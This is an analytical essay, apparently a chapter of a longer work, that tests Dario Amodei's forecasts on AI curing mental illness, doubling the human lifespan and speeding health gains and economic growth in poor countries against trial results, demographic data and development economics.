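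Amodei guesses that this work would cure or prevent most mental illness within a century without AI, and so might do it in 5 to 10 years with AI. The conditions he names include depression, schizophrenia, addiction and post-traumatic stress disorder. He is much less certain about conditions that may involve differences in the brain's structure, such as psychopathy and some intellectual disabilities. He also expects embryo screening to prevent many cases, and drugs or brain stimulation to help with everyday problems such as a quick temper or poor concentration. He hopes people will also have more moments of joy, insight and peace. He leaves out copying a mind into a computer, which he thinks would probably take longer than ten years.

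Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, calls a cure for mental illness on this schedule "absolute fantasy". The weakest step in Amodei's argument is his guess about what the next century would bring without AI. As he says, neuroscience made enormous progress in the 20th century, but it has helped patients much less than progress against infections or cancer has. The US suicide rate rose by about a third between 1999 and 2018 and has stayed high. Thomas Insel, a psychiatrist who ran the US National Institute of Mental Health for 13 years, later said that he had spent about $20 billion there and helped produce many good papers, but didn't think he had "moved the needle" on suicide, hospital stays or recovery. Making neuroscience ten times faster wouldn't help patients if its discoveries still didn't reach them.

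Amodei could reply that researchers have missed good ideas, and a recent schizophrenia drug is evidence for this. In the 1990s xanomeline reduced psychotic symptoms in people with Alzheimer's, but it caused severe side effects outside the brain. A company eventually paired it with trospium, an old bladder drug that blocks those effects and barely enters the brain. American regulators approved the combination in 2024. Both drugs had existed for decades, so someone could have thought of combining them much earlier.

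Psychiatrists have a more basic problem with diagnosis. Insel wrote in 2013 that their diagnoses rest on agreement about groups of symptoms, whereas doctors can confirm heart disease or lymphoma with a laboratory test. The standard American manual requires at least five of nine symptoms for a diagnosis of major depression, including low mood or loss of interest. This allows 227 combinations of symptoms, and two patients with the diagnosis may share only one symptom. When two clinicians separately interviewed the same patients to test the current manual, their agreement on depression scored only 0.28, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

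If depression is several different diseases, an excellent drug for one of them could look almost useless. Suppose there are five, equally common, and a drug has a standardized effect of 0.8 on one and none on the others. Its average effect would be 0.16. By the formula for trial size, researchers would need about 610 patients per group to detect that effect, compared with about 25 if they could enroll only patients with the disease the drug treats. This is a good argument for Amodei's emphasis on measurement, but also a reason to doubt his timetable, because scientists would have to work out what the diseases are before they could cure them.

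They may not find a clean division. Geneticists have linked nearly 700 genetic variants to depression, most of them with tiny effects, and much of the risk comes from events such as bereavement, violence or losing a job. No drug removes those causes, but a treatment can still help. Amodei thinks many conditions result from something going wrong in the brain's network "at a high level", so the number of variants doesn't refute him.

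One trial of brain stimulation for depression was somewhat encouraging. Researchers used brain scans to choose where to aim magnetic pulses in each patient's brain, and gave ten short sessions a day for five days. Four weeks later, depression scores had fallen by an average of 52.5%, compared with 11.1% after a fake treatment. But only 29 people took part, and all had depression that had resisted other treatments, so the result may not apply to everyone.

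People can already use AI therapy. Dartmouth researchers published the first controlled trial of a therapy chatbot based on generative AI in March 2025. They assigned 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder to use the chatbot, Therabot, or to go on a waiting list. After eight weeks, depression scores had fallen by 7.9 points on a 27-point scale among users with depression, and by 4.2 points among those waiting. The difference is worthwhile, but more than half of the improvement would probably have happened anyway. A waiting list is also an easy comparison, because people on it get no attention. To find out whether Therabot is as good as a human therapist, researchers would have to compare the two directly.

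Even a moderately effective chatbot could help many people, since most of those with a mental illness get no therapy and an AI can talk to millions at once. But the Dartmouth team built Therabot for therapy and watched its conversations for signs of danger, while most people who confide in an AI use a general chatbot. Researchers from MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT every day for four weeks. Those who chose to spend the most time with it tended to end up lonelier and more dependent on it, although loneliness may have led people to use it more.

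## Whether AI could double the human lifespan

Amodei's list of medical advances includes a doubling of the human lifespan to 150 years. He gives three main reasons for thinking this possible. Life expectancy rose from about 40 to 75 years during the 20th century, so another doubling would be "on trend" for a compressed 21st century. Some drugs already increase the maximum lifespan of rats by 25–50%. And some turtles live for 200 years, which he takes as proof that humans are not at a theoretical limit.

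The historical figures measure life expectancy, the average age at death implied by current death rates, while the rat figures measure maximum lifespan, the greatest age any individual reaches. The longest-lived person on record is Jeanne Calment, a Frenchwoman who died in 1997 at 122. In Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Life expectancy may be reaching upper limits—for now* (2024), the ageing researcher William Mair describes a study of countries with long-lived populations in which life expectancy rose between 1990 and 2019, but maximum lifespan did not.

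### Why the historical trend is weak support

Life expectancy can rise greatly without old people living any longer. Suppose that 40% of babies die on their first birthday and everyone else dies at 66. Life expectancy is then 40. If those babies also lived to 66, it would rise to 66.

According to *Compression of Morbidity 1980–2011*, American life expectancy at birth rose from 49.2 years in 1900 to 77.9 in 2007, a gain of almost 29 years. Over the same period, remaining life expectancy at age 65 rose by only about seven years, from roughly 12 to 19.

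In *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains*, Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas (2025) divided gains in life expectancy by the age at which death rates fell. Among Swiss people born between 1900 and 1938, each year's babies lived on average 0.52 years longer than those born the year before. Fewer deaths before the age of five contributed 0.24 years and fewer deaths between 5 and 20 another 0.06, together 58% of the gain. Medicine can't repeat that part of the gain, because few children in rich countries now die.

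Amodei concedes that slowing ageing will take different treatments from those that saved children, but he argues in a footnote that any smooth trend in something complex combines many dissimilar causes, and that human science would probably have found a way to continue the rise in life expectancy. The historical record offers some support for this. *A set of indicators for decomposing the secular increase of life expectancy* explains that the gains came first from fewer deaths among infants and then, after the 1950s, from fewer deaths among old people. In the 1960s, according to *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity*, many experts thought that death rates had little further to fall, but deaths from heart disease and stroke then dropped sharply.

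But even if the trend continues for another century, life expectancy would rise from 75 to about 105, not 150. Scientific American's *Human Longevity May Have Reached its Upper Limit* puts the 20th-century gain in developed countries at about three years per decade, or 30 years per century. To get 150, Amodei has to assume that life expectancy doubles every century, so that the next century adds 75 years when the last added 35.

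### The arithmetic of ageing

After childhood, the risk of dying rises exponentially with age, a pattern called the Gompertz law. For adults it doubles about every eight years, according to Works in Progress' *The perks of being a mole rat*. In plain notation,

risk at age x = risk at 30 × 2^((x − 30) ÷ 8).

A 70-year-old is five doublings past 30, and so is 32 times as likely to die in the next year as a 30-year-old.

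If new treatments halved the risk of death at every age, a 78-year-old would have the risk that a 70-year-old has today, and people would live about eight years longer. To add n years this way, treatments would have to divide the risk by 2^(n ÷ 8).

| Risk of dying at every adult age | Years added | Typical age at death, if it is now 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Half of today's | 8 | 88 |
| A tenth | 27 | 107 |
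| A hundredth | 53 | 133 |
| One 430th | 70 | 150 |

With a 430-fold reduction, an 80-year-old would be about as likely to die in the next year as a ten-year-old is now.

The same arithmetic explains why curing any one disease adds so little. Gandjour (2021), in *The price of curing cancer*, recalculated German life expectancy at birth assuming that nobody died of cancer and all other risks stayed the same. It rose by only 3.25 years, because most people saved from cancer are old and die of something else fairly soon. Gandjour cites similar results from the Netherlands (3.6 years for girls and 4.1 for boys) and the United States (two to three years). Cancer causes about a quarter of German deaths, and by the eight-year rule, removing a quarter of the risk at every age adds 3.3 years, almost exactly Gandjour's result.

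Partial progress against cancer adds even less. Spanish men gained 9.0 years of life expectancy between 1980 and 2024, and women gained 8.1. Llorca, Gómez-Acebo and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Changes in life expectancy due to trends in cancer mortality rates* that falling cancer death rates contributed only 0.62 years of the gain for men and 0.80 for women.

A treatment could instead slow the rise in the risk of death with age. If people aged at half speed from 30 onwards, their risk would double every 16 years. By the formula, someone who would have died at 80 would then die at about 114. This is less than the 130 they would reach if the 50 years after 30 simply became 100, because people would spend twice as long at each stage of ageing and so have twice as long to die in it. Ageing would have to slow to about 30% of its normal speed for people to typically die at 150. Starting late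 would help much less. A 60-year-old who began ageing at half speed would gain about nine years and die at around 91.

Doubling the human lifespan requires treatments that slow or reverse ageing itself, so Amodei could be wrong about lifespan even if he is right about every disease on his list.

### Olshansky's study and the replies to it

S. Jay Olshansky, who studies population health at the University of Illinois Chicago, predicted in 1990 that life expectancy was unlikely to pass 85. In 2024 he and three colleagues tested this with data from the eight countries with the longest-lived populations, plus Hong Kong and the United States. UIC's *Despite medical advances, life expectancy gains are slowing* reports that life expectancy in the longest-lived populations had risen by an average of only six and a half years since 1990. That is about 2.2 years per decade over the 29 years of data.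 South Korea and Hong Kong were exceptions to the slowdown, perhaps because their large gains had started later.

If death rates follow current patterns, an average of 5.1% of girls and 1.8% of boys born today in the populations studied would reach 100. Olshansky's team also calculated that under radical life extension, 6% of Japanese women would live to 150 and about one in five past 120. Scientific American quotes Olshansky as hoping that readers would find this ridiculous without his having to use the word.

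*Have We Maxed Out on Life Expectancy Gains?*, from the longevity advocacy site Lifespan.io, describes how each extra year of life expectancy is harder to gain. Raising women's life expectancy from 88 to 89 would require death rates at all ages to fall by 20.3%. The eight-year rule implies a fall of only about 8%, so the table above probably overstates the gains. The researchers calculated that a life expectancy of 110 would require curing or eliminating most of today's major causes of death. Amodei forecasts roughly that for disease, but a life expectancy of 110 would still be 40 years short of 150.

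Andrade and colleagues also used six methods to forecast life expectancy for people born between 1939 and 2000 in 23 rich countries. All six predicted that gains would slow, by 37–52% in the countries with the longest lives, and that no group born in those years would live to 100 on average. More than half of the slowdown came from deaths before the age of five, which demographers have already counted, so better medicine for adults can't undo that part.

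Researchers who hope to treat ageing mostly accept these numbers. Matt Kaeberlein, a prominent ageing researcher, says in the same Lifespan.io article that without new medicine, the limit seems to be 120–130 years for an individual and close to 100 for a population's average. These researchers object to the study's title, which called radical life extension in this century implausible. Aubrey de Grey, who has campaigned for anti-ageing research for decades, said the study gave no basis for calling a breakthrough against ageing implausible. He is right that past death rates can't show what a new kind of treatment would do. Olshansky himself calls the limit "a glass ceiling, not a brick wall" and wants more research into slowing ageing.

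In 2000, the biologist Steven Austad bet Olshansky that the first person to live to 150 was already alive. Both agreed that Austad could win only if scientists found a way to treat ageing, probably by the middle of this century. Austad says the new study "changes nothing about our bet".

The slowdown doesn't refute Amodei's forecast either, because it happened without powerful AI. But it does weaken his footnote, where he expected human science to continue the trend even without AI, since the trend has been slowing in the countries where people live longest.

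### What drugs have done in animals

For the claim about rats, Amodei links to a study of mice. In *Inhibition of IL-11 signalling extends mammalian healthspan and lifespan*, Widjaja, Lim and colleagues (2024) blocked a protein that promotes inflammation. Kent (2024) explains in *IL‐11* that mice without the gene for this protein lived 24.9% longer on average. An antibody against the protein extended average lifespan by more than 20%, even though treatment began at 75 weeks, middle age for a mouse. The late start makes the antibody result more relevant to people already alive, but both increases are in average lifespan and fall at the bottom of Amodei's range.

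The best check on such claims is a US government programme that tests each drug at three separate laboratories, in genetically varied mice. Rapamycin, which doctors give to transplant patients to suppress the immune system, has repeatedly extended the mice's lifespan, and high doses raised the median by roughly a quarter. Resveratrol, a much-publicised compound in red wine, did not extend lifespan in these tests, and neither metformin nor nicotinamide riboside produced a significant increase on its own. Other groups have reported increases of around 30% from combining rapamycin with a second drug. There is therefore good evidence that drugs can produce a 25% increase in mice, but no comparable evidence for a 50% increase.

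Even the full claim would fall short if it carried over to people. An increase of 25–50% would turn 80 years into 100–120.

The effect probably won't carry over fully to people, because lifespan seems easier to extend in short-lived animals. Silencing a single gene nearly doubles a worm's life, according to *Why We Can Thrive past Seventy‐Five*. Mice that can't respond to growth hormone, which acts through a related system, live roughly 20–50% longer. People with the equivalent mutation rarely get cancer or diabetes, but they don't seem to live longer than their relatives. Cancer also kills most laboratory mice, so a drug that prevents tumours can greatly extend their lives without slowing the rest of ageing. Gandjour calculates that such a drug would add about three years of life in Germany.

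Turtles can live for two centuries, but they are cold-blooded and have slow metabolisms. The bowhead whale is a better example because it is a mammal, and it can probably live for more than 200 years. Naked mole rats may be even more encouraging, because their risk of dying doesn't seem to rise with age. These animals show that ageing at the human rate is not a law of nature. But their long lives evolved over millions of years in bodies different from ours, so they don't show that a drug could slow ageing as much in an adult human.

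*Extending maximal human lifespan* uses a simple model to work out what a drug would have to change to extend maximum lifespan. The body's sources of damage are like houses that produce rubbish, and its repair systems are like trucks that remove it. The number of houses grows with age while the number of trucks stays the same, so the houses eventually produce more rubbish than the trucks can remove. A drug would have to slow the building of houses or provide more trucks. In this model, evolution has changed the building rate ten-million-fold between yeast and humans, but humans, as the longest-lived primates, may already be near their natural limit.

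*Biodemography of Aging, Celebrating James W. Vaupel, PhD* (Christensen, 2023) describes research on several primate populations. The research found that life expectancy can keep improving but that people probably can't slow the rate of ageing. But none of the animals studied had received a treatment designed to slow ageing.

### Making old cells young again

Cell reprogramming is the most ambitious approach now in human trials. Shinya Yamanaka won a Nobel Prize in 2012 for using four genes to return adult cells to an embryo-like state. A fully reprogrammed cell loses its specialized function, which would be disastrous in a working organ. Partial reprogramming is meant to stop the process earlier, when the cell has regained some features of youth but still does its job.

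AI has already contributed to the laboratory work. In August 2025 OpenAI and Retro Biosciences, a start-up that works on ageing, reported that an AI model had redesigned two of Yamanaka's proteins. In a dish, cells given the new versions showed more than 50 times as much of certain reprogramming markers as cells given the originals.

A person received partial reprogramming for the first time in 2026, in a trial run by the Boston company Life Biosciences. Ledford (2026) explains in *World-first* that the company uses three of Yamanaka's genes to treat a form of glaucoma, which damages the nerve between the eye and the brain. A virus carries the genes into the nerve cells, where they switch on only while the patient takes an antibiotic. Because reprogramming might turn some cells cancerous, it is important that doctors can stop the antibiotic if something goes wrong. The company plans to treat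 up to 12 people with glaucoma.

By October three people had received the treatment. Park (2026) reports in *Eye Cells May Have Been Rejuvenated for the First Time in People* that it appeared safe and that two of them showed early signs of better vision. Three patients are too few to establish that the treatment is safe or that it improves vision, and any cancer it caused could take years to appear.

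A successful trial would still reveal little about lifespan, because aging of the optic nerve isn't fatal. The company says it is treating "one age-related disease at a time" and is not attempting to rejuvenate the whole body. Researchers at another company tried that in very old mice by giving them reprogramming genes, and reported in 2024 that the median remaining lifespan had increased by 109%. Untreated mice of that age had only about nine weeks left, so the treated mice lived about 7% longer counted from birth, far short of the doubling Amodei wants.

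### Why nobody could confirm a doubling in time

Amodei guesses that researchers most need a reliable marker of ageing that is not "Goodhart-able". Goodhart's law holds that a measure becomes unreliable when people make it their target. He wants a test that shows within months whether a treatment is slowing ageing, so that scientists can discard failures and try again.

Without such a marker, trials would be far too slow, and a normal five-year trial could easily miss even a very effective drug. A drug that halved the speed of ageing would let people who started it at 30 live to about 114. Suppose researchers tested it on 85-year-olds, 10% of whom would normally die in the next year. By the Gompertz formula, about 47% of the untreated group would die within five years, compared with 43% of the treated group. A trial would need around 2,800 people per group to detect that difference reliably.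 A trial in 50-year-olds would need about 46,000 per group.

Scientists already have candidates for a faster test, called ageing clocks. The best-known kind measures chemical tags on DNA that change with age. In 2013 Steve Horvath combined measurements from 353 DNA sites into a formula that estimated a person's age with a typical error of 3.6 years. But a clock that predicted calendar age perfectly would be useless for this purpose, since it would give a healthy 60-year-old and a dying one the same reading. Newer clocks predict illness or death instead, which is closer to what Amodei needs.

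They still have serious weaknesses:

- Readings are noisy. Researchers who ran the same samples twice through several well-known clocks got results that differed by up to nine years.
- Clocks disagree about treatments. In a two-year trial of 220 healthy adults, those who had to eat less aged 2–3% more slowly according to one clock, but two others found no significant change.
- A tag may accompany ageing without causing it, much as grey hair does. A drug that changed the tags could then improve the reading as hair dye improves someone's appearance, without adding a day of life.

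The last weakness, which bone density also had in the fluoride trial, is the hardest to fix. AI could search existing data for better clocks, but researchers cannot prove that a drug's effect on a clock predicts its effect on survival until some participants die.

Amodei admits in another footnote that scientists might double the human lifespan within his 5 to 10 years without knowing it yet. Nobody alive today can turn 150 before 2059, so for decades any claim of success would rest on biomarkers and early falls in death rates.

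### Escape velocity

Amodei writes that once people live to 150, they may reach "escape velocity" and be able to live as long as they want, but that there is no guarantee biology allows it. FoundMyFitness' *How AI Could Accelerate Longevity Research* defines "longevity escape velocity" as the point at which medicine adds more than a year of remaining life expectancy for every year that passes. The New Yorker's *How to Live Forever and Get Rich Doing It* (2025) credits de Grey with coining the phrase in 2004.

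A 60-year-old who begins ageing at half speed has about 31 years to wait for a better treatment, compared with about 22 otherwise, so the idea doesn't require a treatment that lasts forever. *Escape Velocity* (de Grey, 2004) discusses a dispute over whether medicine could extend life by only about 30%, as David Sinclair, whose laboratory later did the mouse work behind the glaucoma trial, had suggested. De Grey sided with Sinclair's opponent, who had argued that modest success in science often leads to much more.

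Under the Gompertz law, an adult's risk of dying rises by roughly 9% with each year of age. To cancel that out, medicine would have to cut the risk at every age by about 8.3% a year. The age-adjusted American death rate fell by about 0.9% a year between 1990 and 2019, so a tenfold speed-up would be just enough. This match is a coincidence, but it is probably the best argument for taking the idea seriously.

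But the speed-up would have to last. Ten years of it would equal a century of progress at the recent American pace, cutting death rates by about 61% and adding roughly 11 years of life. To go on living after that, people would need progress to continue at the same rate indefinitely, even after the most easily prevented causes of death were gone. The treatments would also have to work in people who were already old, and researchers would have to test each one before the years gained from the last ran out.

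If ageing stopped entirely, people would still die from accidents, murder and illnesses unrelated to age. A person who kept the death risk of a 30-year-old, about 0.08% a year, would live another 1,250 years on average.

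## Health and economic growth in poor countries

A drug that slowed ageing would do little for most people if only rich countries could afford it. Amodei writes that it would be "a terrible moral failure" if AI made rich countries richer and healthier but did little for the rest. Income per person is about $2,000 a year in sub-Saharan Africa and about $75,000 in the United States, and many people in poor countries still lack treatments that are decades old.

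Amodei expects two of his limiting factors, constraints from humans and intrinsic complexity, to matter much more in an economy than in a laboratory. Corruption and poverty, for example, reinforce each other. He also doubts that AI could solve the "socialist calculation problem", the problem of how a central planner could know enough about people's wants and costs to do better than market prices. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson suggested to him that companies like Walmart and Uber may be starting to know that much about their customers. Even if AI could solve the problem, Amodei doesn't think governments would, or should, hand over their economic policy.

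Amodei is still hopeful because people have eradicated smallpox and several countries have gone from poor to rich, and he thinks good decisions mattered in both cases. This hope underlies his guess that about half of AI's health benefits could reach the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years. It also underlies his "dream scenario" of 20% annual growth, with half coming from better economic decisions made with AI and half from new technology spreading on its own.

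### How quickly treatments reach poor countries

The health target covers the same years in which AI is supposed to be making the discoveries. Suppose that new treatments appear at a steady rate for ten years, and that each takes d years to reach the poorest countries. Then

share that has arrived after ten years = 1 − d ÷ 10.

For half of them to arrive in time, the average delay can be no more than five years.

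European regulators gave the first malaria vaccine, RTS,S, a favourable opinion in July 2015, but the World Health Organization wanted pilot programmes in three African countries first and did not recommend it widely until 2021. The first routine programme outside those pilots began in Cameroon in January 2024, eight and a half years after the regulators' opinion. A second vaccine, R21, went from recommendation to routine use in about nine months. Both vaccines normally require four doses, and their protection fades. Amodei hopes for a malaria vaccine that people need only once, which would make delivery much simpler.

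Lenacapavir, an injection that prevents HIV for six months, is the best recent evidence for Amodei's optimism. None of the 2,134 young women who received it in one African trial caught the virus. American regulators approved it in June 2025, and the first doses reached Zambia and Eswatini that November. Generic manufacturers have agreed to sell it in poor countries for about $40 a year from 2027, compared with an American list price of more than $28,000.

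Even very effective health programmes in poor countries will still need donors. In 2025 the US government cancelled most of its foreign aid programmes, and the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation estimated that worldwide aid for health fell by 21% that year. The Gates Foundation projected that deaths of children under five would rise from 4.6 million to 4.8 million, the first increase this century. AI could help the remaining money go further. Amodei was an early donor to GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and learned there that some health charities are far more effective than others.

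Good organization can achieve a lot with simple tools. Guinea worm disease has no vaccine or cure, yet campaigns to filter drinking water and keep infected people out of water sources cut cases from about 3.5 million a year in the mid-1980s to 15 in 2024. That took almost four decades, and for Amodei's forecast to hold, AI would have to help people carry out such campaigns much faster.

Amodei's most ambitious idea is to target the mosquitoes that spread disease, which is easier than treating millions of people one by one because it needs only one central decision. In a trial in the Indonesian city of Yogyakarta, releasing mosquitoes with a bacterium that stops them from spreading dengue cut cases by 77%. A gene drive, which makes nearly all of an animal's offspring inherit a chosen gene, might go further and wipe out the mosquitoes that carry malaria. But a single government can block this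 kind of work. In August 2025, Burkina Faso's government halted a project working towards gene drives, days after the project's scientists had released modified mosquitoes that did not contain one.

### The arithmetic of 20% growth

Amodei says growth of 20% a year would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's current income per person, about $13,000, in 5 to 10 years. At that rate, output would grow to about 2.5 times its starting level in five years and 6.2 times in ten, so the region would get there only near the end of that range.

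It also leaves out population growth. Sub-Saharan Africa's population grows by about 2.5% a year, so 20% annual growth in total output is about 17% per person (1.2 ÷ 1.025 − 1).

| Growth in total output | Population growth | Income per person after 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | None | $5,000 | $12,400 |
| 20% | 2.5% | $4,400 | $9,700 |
| 10% (East Asia's record) | 2.5% | $2,800 | $4,100 |
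| 4% (close to the recent African rate) | 2.5% | $2,200 | $2,300 |

With population growth included, Africa would need almost 12 years to reach China's current income. Still, $9,700 would be an astonishing improvement.

Amodei's other comparison is weaker. He writes that 20% annual growth would raise much of the rest of the developing world above current American income. To reach the American level of $75,000 per person in ten years, a country would have to start at about $12,000. India starts at about $2,700 and would reach about $16,700. Adjusted for India's lower prices, its income is about $11,000 and would reach roughly $68,000, which is much closer to the American level but still below it.

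Amodei's precedent is East Asia, where several economies grew by around 10% a year in the late 20th century. He credits their planners with a few key policies, such as promoting exports and not relying on natural resources. In 1995 the economist Alwyn Young found that most of the growth in Hong Kong, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan came from more people working, more schooling and far more investment, rather than from using workers and capital more efficiently. Singapore raised investment from about 11% of its output to about 40%. Its planners made good decisions, but carrying them out required decades of saving.

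A rough formula shows how much harder 20% would be:

share of output invested = growth rate × investment needed for each extra dollar of yearly output.

If each extra dollar of output takes $3 of investment, growing by 10% a year means investing 30% of output, which several Asian countries managed. Growing by 20% means investing 60%, and a country where most people are poor can't save that much. AI would have to make investment about twice as productive, or foreigners would have to supply a great deal of the money.

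Guyana has grown faster than this, by about 40% a year on average from 2020 to 2024, because oil production had just begun in a country of roughly 800,000 people. Most countries can't copy Guyana's oil boom, and Amodei praises East Asia for not relying on that kind of resource wealth.

Amodei also expects better health to raise growth, and says that ending AIDS, malaria and parasitic worms would transform productivity. Researchers in Kenya found that people who had received two or three extra years of deworming treatment as children earned about 13% more per hour as adults. They measured earnings up to 20 years after the treatment, so the economic benefit would mostly come after the 5 to 10 years that Amodei's forecast covers. Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson found in 2007 that the large health improvements of the mid-20th century did not noticeably raise income per person, partly because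 populations grew. Other economists dispute that result, but the finding is a reason not to count on better health to add several percentage points to growth.

### Whether poor countries lack good advice

Amodei imagines "AI finance ministers and central bankers" matching or beating East Asia's growth record. This assumes that poor countries stay poor largely because their leaders make mistakes. In *Why Nations Fail* (2012), Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that rulers often know their policies impoverish the country but keep them to stay in power. A cleverer adviser would not change that motive. Schram (2024) makes a similar criticism in *The AI Development Fallacy*. He thinks Amodei's essay does not seriously address the historical, political and institutional barriers that survived earlier technological revolutions.

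The development economist Lant Pritchett, who celebrates how much life in poor countries has improved, nonetheless says in *A new paper about development and aid–and monkeys* that programmes with very large effects on the incomes of people in a given place are relatively rare. Amodei's case is strongest for governments that want growth but don't know how to get it. Some surely exist, though Amodei doesn't estimate how many.

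Small businesses provide a more direct test, because their owners clearly want to make money. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) ran an experiment with 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs and gave a randomly chosen group a business assistant powered by GPT-4. The published version of the paper reports no detectable average effect on revenue or profit. Entrepreneurs who had been doing badly did nearly 10% worse because of the assistant, while those who had been doing well may have gained more than 15%.

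Both groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, so the difference seems to come from which suggestions they chose to follow. Someone who already runs a business well can probably tell which plausible suggestions suit it. A better model than GPT-4 would give fewer bad suggestions, and an agent that did the work itself would leave the owner less to judge. But a weak government with an AI finance minister could have the same problem as a weak entrepreneur, because officials would still have to choose which advice to follow.

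### AI in schools and clinics

The results for tutoring are better. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) studied first-year senior secondary students at nine public schools in Benin City, Nigeria. *Generative AI Now Proven to Advance Learning Outcomes in Nigeria* (Vota, 2025) puts the number of students at 800. A lottery decided which volunteers could attend twelve 90-minute sessions after school, where pairs of students practised English with Microsoft's Copilot under a teacher's supervision. After six weeks, students who had won a place scored 0.31 standard deviations higher on a test of English, digital skills and knowledge of AI. They also scored 0.21 standard deviations higher on their ordinary end-of-year English exam, which covered much more than the sessions had.

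The World Bank researchers equate the gain of 0.31 standard deviations with 1.5 to 2 years of normal schooling. That sounds enormous partly because students in poor countries learn so little in a normal year. *Five recent AI tutoring studies* traces the comparison to an estimate that each school year raises literacy by 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations. But the 0.31 includes questions about AI. For English alone the gain was 0.23, or about 1.1 to 1.5 years. The programme also offered students 18 hours of extra supervised study, so the trial can't separate the benefit of the chatbot from that of the extra time.

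A trial in Sierra Leone avoided this problem by using AI during ordinary maths lessons. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes 1,763 students in 48 classrooms. Half of the classrooms used Gemini in about half of their lessons for eight weeks. Scores in those classrooms rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the others, enough to move an average student from the 50th percentile to the 60th. The plausible range was wide, from 0.03 to 0.49. An outside organization wrote and ran the tests, though Google was evaluating its own product.

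These gains may shrink over time. In a two-year trial at 18 middle schools in Tennessee, *One Click Away* found that access to an AI tutor improved maths scores by only 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations per school year. AI may have had less to add there because the students already had better schools. But the African trials were too short to show whether enthusiasm lasts.

Stronger students gained more in both African trials. In Sierra Leone, Google estimates that a student one standard deviation above average gained about 0.45 standard deviations, while a student one standard deviation below average gained only about 0.06. Google suspects that weak reading, unfamiliarity with computers and low motivation held the weaker students back.

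Medical advice is closer to Amodei's main interest. Sub-Saharan Africa needs more of it, with about 0.3 doctors per 1,000 people, less than a tenth of the rich-country average. In Kenya, clinical officers with a three-year diploma often do a doctor's work. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) examined 39,849 visits to clinics run by Penda Health in Nairobi, where an AI system checks clinicians' notes and warns them about possible mistakes. Clinicians with the system made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

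*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) then tested whether patients at 16 Penda clinics did better when clinicians used the system. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without it and followed 9,691 patients for two weeks. Treatment failed in 2.2% of cases with AI and 2.0% without it. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, the researchers estimated that AI lowered the odds of failure by 23%, but the plausible range ran from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase. They concluded that any benefit was probably modest.

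The tool did improve the clinicians' notes, including their recorded diagnoses and treatment plans. Experts reviewed 1,000 of its most serious warnings and judged 92% mostly or entirely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 20% of those cases and ignored it in 23%. The experts thought most of the clinicians' decisions about whether to follow it were unjustified.

The system is so cheap that even a modest benefit would be worth having. Running the model cost four cents per patient, or $40 per 1,000 patients. The best estimate was five fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients, so each failure avoided would cost $8 if the effect is real. Michigan Public (2026) notes that the trial used GPT-4o, now an old model. It also quotes a clinician who says a warning led her to refer a child she would otherwise have sent home. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis. A newer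 model might catch more such cases, but clinicians would still have to heed its warnings and have specialists to refer patients to.

### Factories and call centres

Poor countries have traditionally become richer by selling goods that low wages let them make cheaply. AI could remove this advantage. Korinek and Stiglitz, in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, warn that automation could reverse what developing countries have gained from joining the world economy. American Affairs adds that most emerging markets have never found another source of lasting growth comparable to manufacturing. Amodei mentions the danger, particularly for countries that have not yet industrialized, but leaves it to economists and policymakers to solve.

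Call centres are an early test because chatbots can already do much of the work. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, reports that worldwide call-centre employment is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. It has fallen year on year in each of the last eight quarters and in no other quarter since 2009. The decline started in rich countries. In middle-income countries, call-centre jobs grew along with other office work until ChatGPT's release. Since then they have stalled or declined, while other office work has kept growing.

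In the middle-income countries that Revelio studied, only 10.8% of workers who moved to other jobs went into technical support, customer success, or software and data, where median pay was 7–13% higher. Half went into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money.

Employment has instead grown in the Philippines, one of the largest suppliers of such work. The country's contact centres and business-process firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025, for a total of 1.68 million, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). *The AI boom hasn't stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor* (Rogelberg, 2026) also described overseas call-centre employment as still growing rapidly in May.

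Both sets of figures could be right. The Philippine total includes other office services, and companies may be closing call centres in rich countries while sending some of the remaining work to cheaper ones. AI can also make workers more valuable. The Straits Times cites a 2025 study in which AI helped customer support staff resolve 15% more problems per hour, with the largest gains among the least experienced. The pattern was reversed among Kenyan entrepreneurs, probably because a support worker's task is much narrower than running a business.

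The Philippine industry has nevertheless lowered its expectations. It had aimed to employ 2.5 million people by 2028 across all its technology and office services, and now hopes for 2.14 million at best. The old target would have required growth of about 9.6% a year from 2025. The new one requires about 4%, close to the 3.7% growth in 2025. The Straits Times says that the old target may just have been too ambitious, and that American proposals to discourage offshoring are another threat. Hiring might also have been stronger without AI, but it's impossible to tell from industry totals.

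Latham-Proença (2026), in *Catch-up growth after AI*, is more hopeful about the long run. In this model, machines gradually become cheap enough to do more tasks, first in rich economies and then, after a fixed delay, in poorer ones. Poor countries therefore go through the same acceleration later. The accompanying post, *The staggering welfare consequences of catch-up growth after AI*, gives output as

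output = (K ÷ f)^f × (L ÷ (1 − f))^(1 − f),

where K is capital, L is labour and f is the share of tasks that machines do. The formula is a geometric mean, so it assumes weaker bottlenecks than Benjamin Jones does for research.

It also shows why investment matters so much. Suppose two countries each have one unit of labour, and the share of tasks done by machines rises from 30% to 60% in both. Output more than doubles, from 3.7 to 7.8, in a country with ten units of capital, but rises by only about 6%, from 1.84 to 1.96, in a country with one unit. AI that can do more tasks is of little use to a country that can't afford the machines, power stations and computers needed to do them.

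### Who gets the benefits and who refuses them

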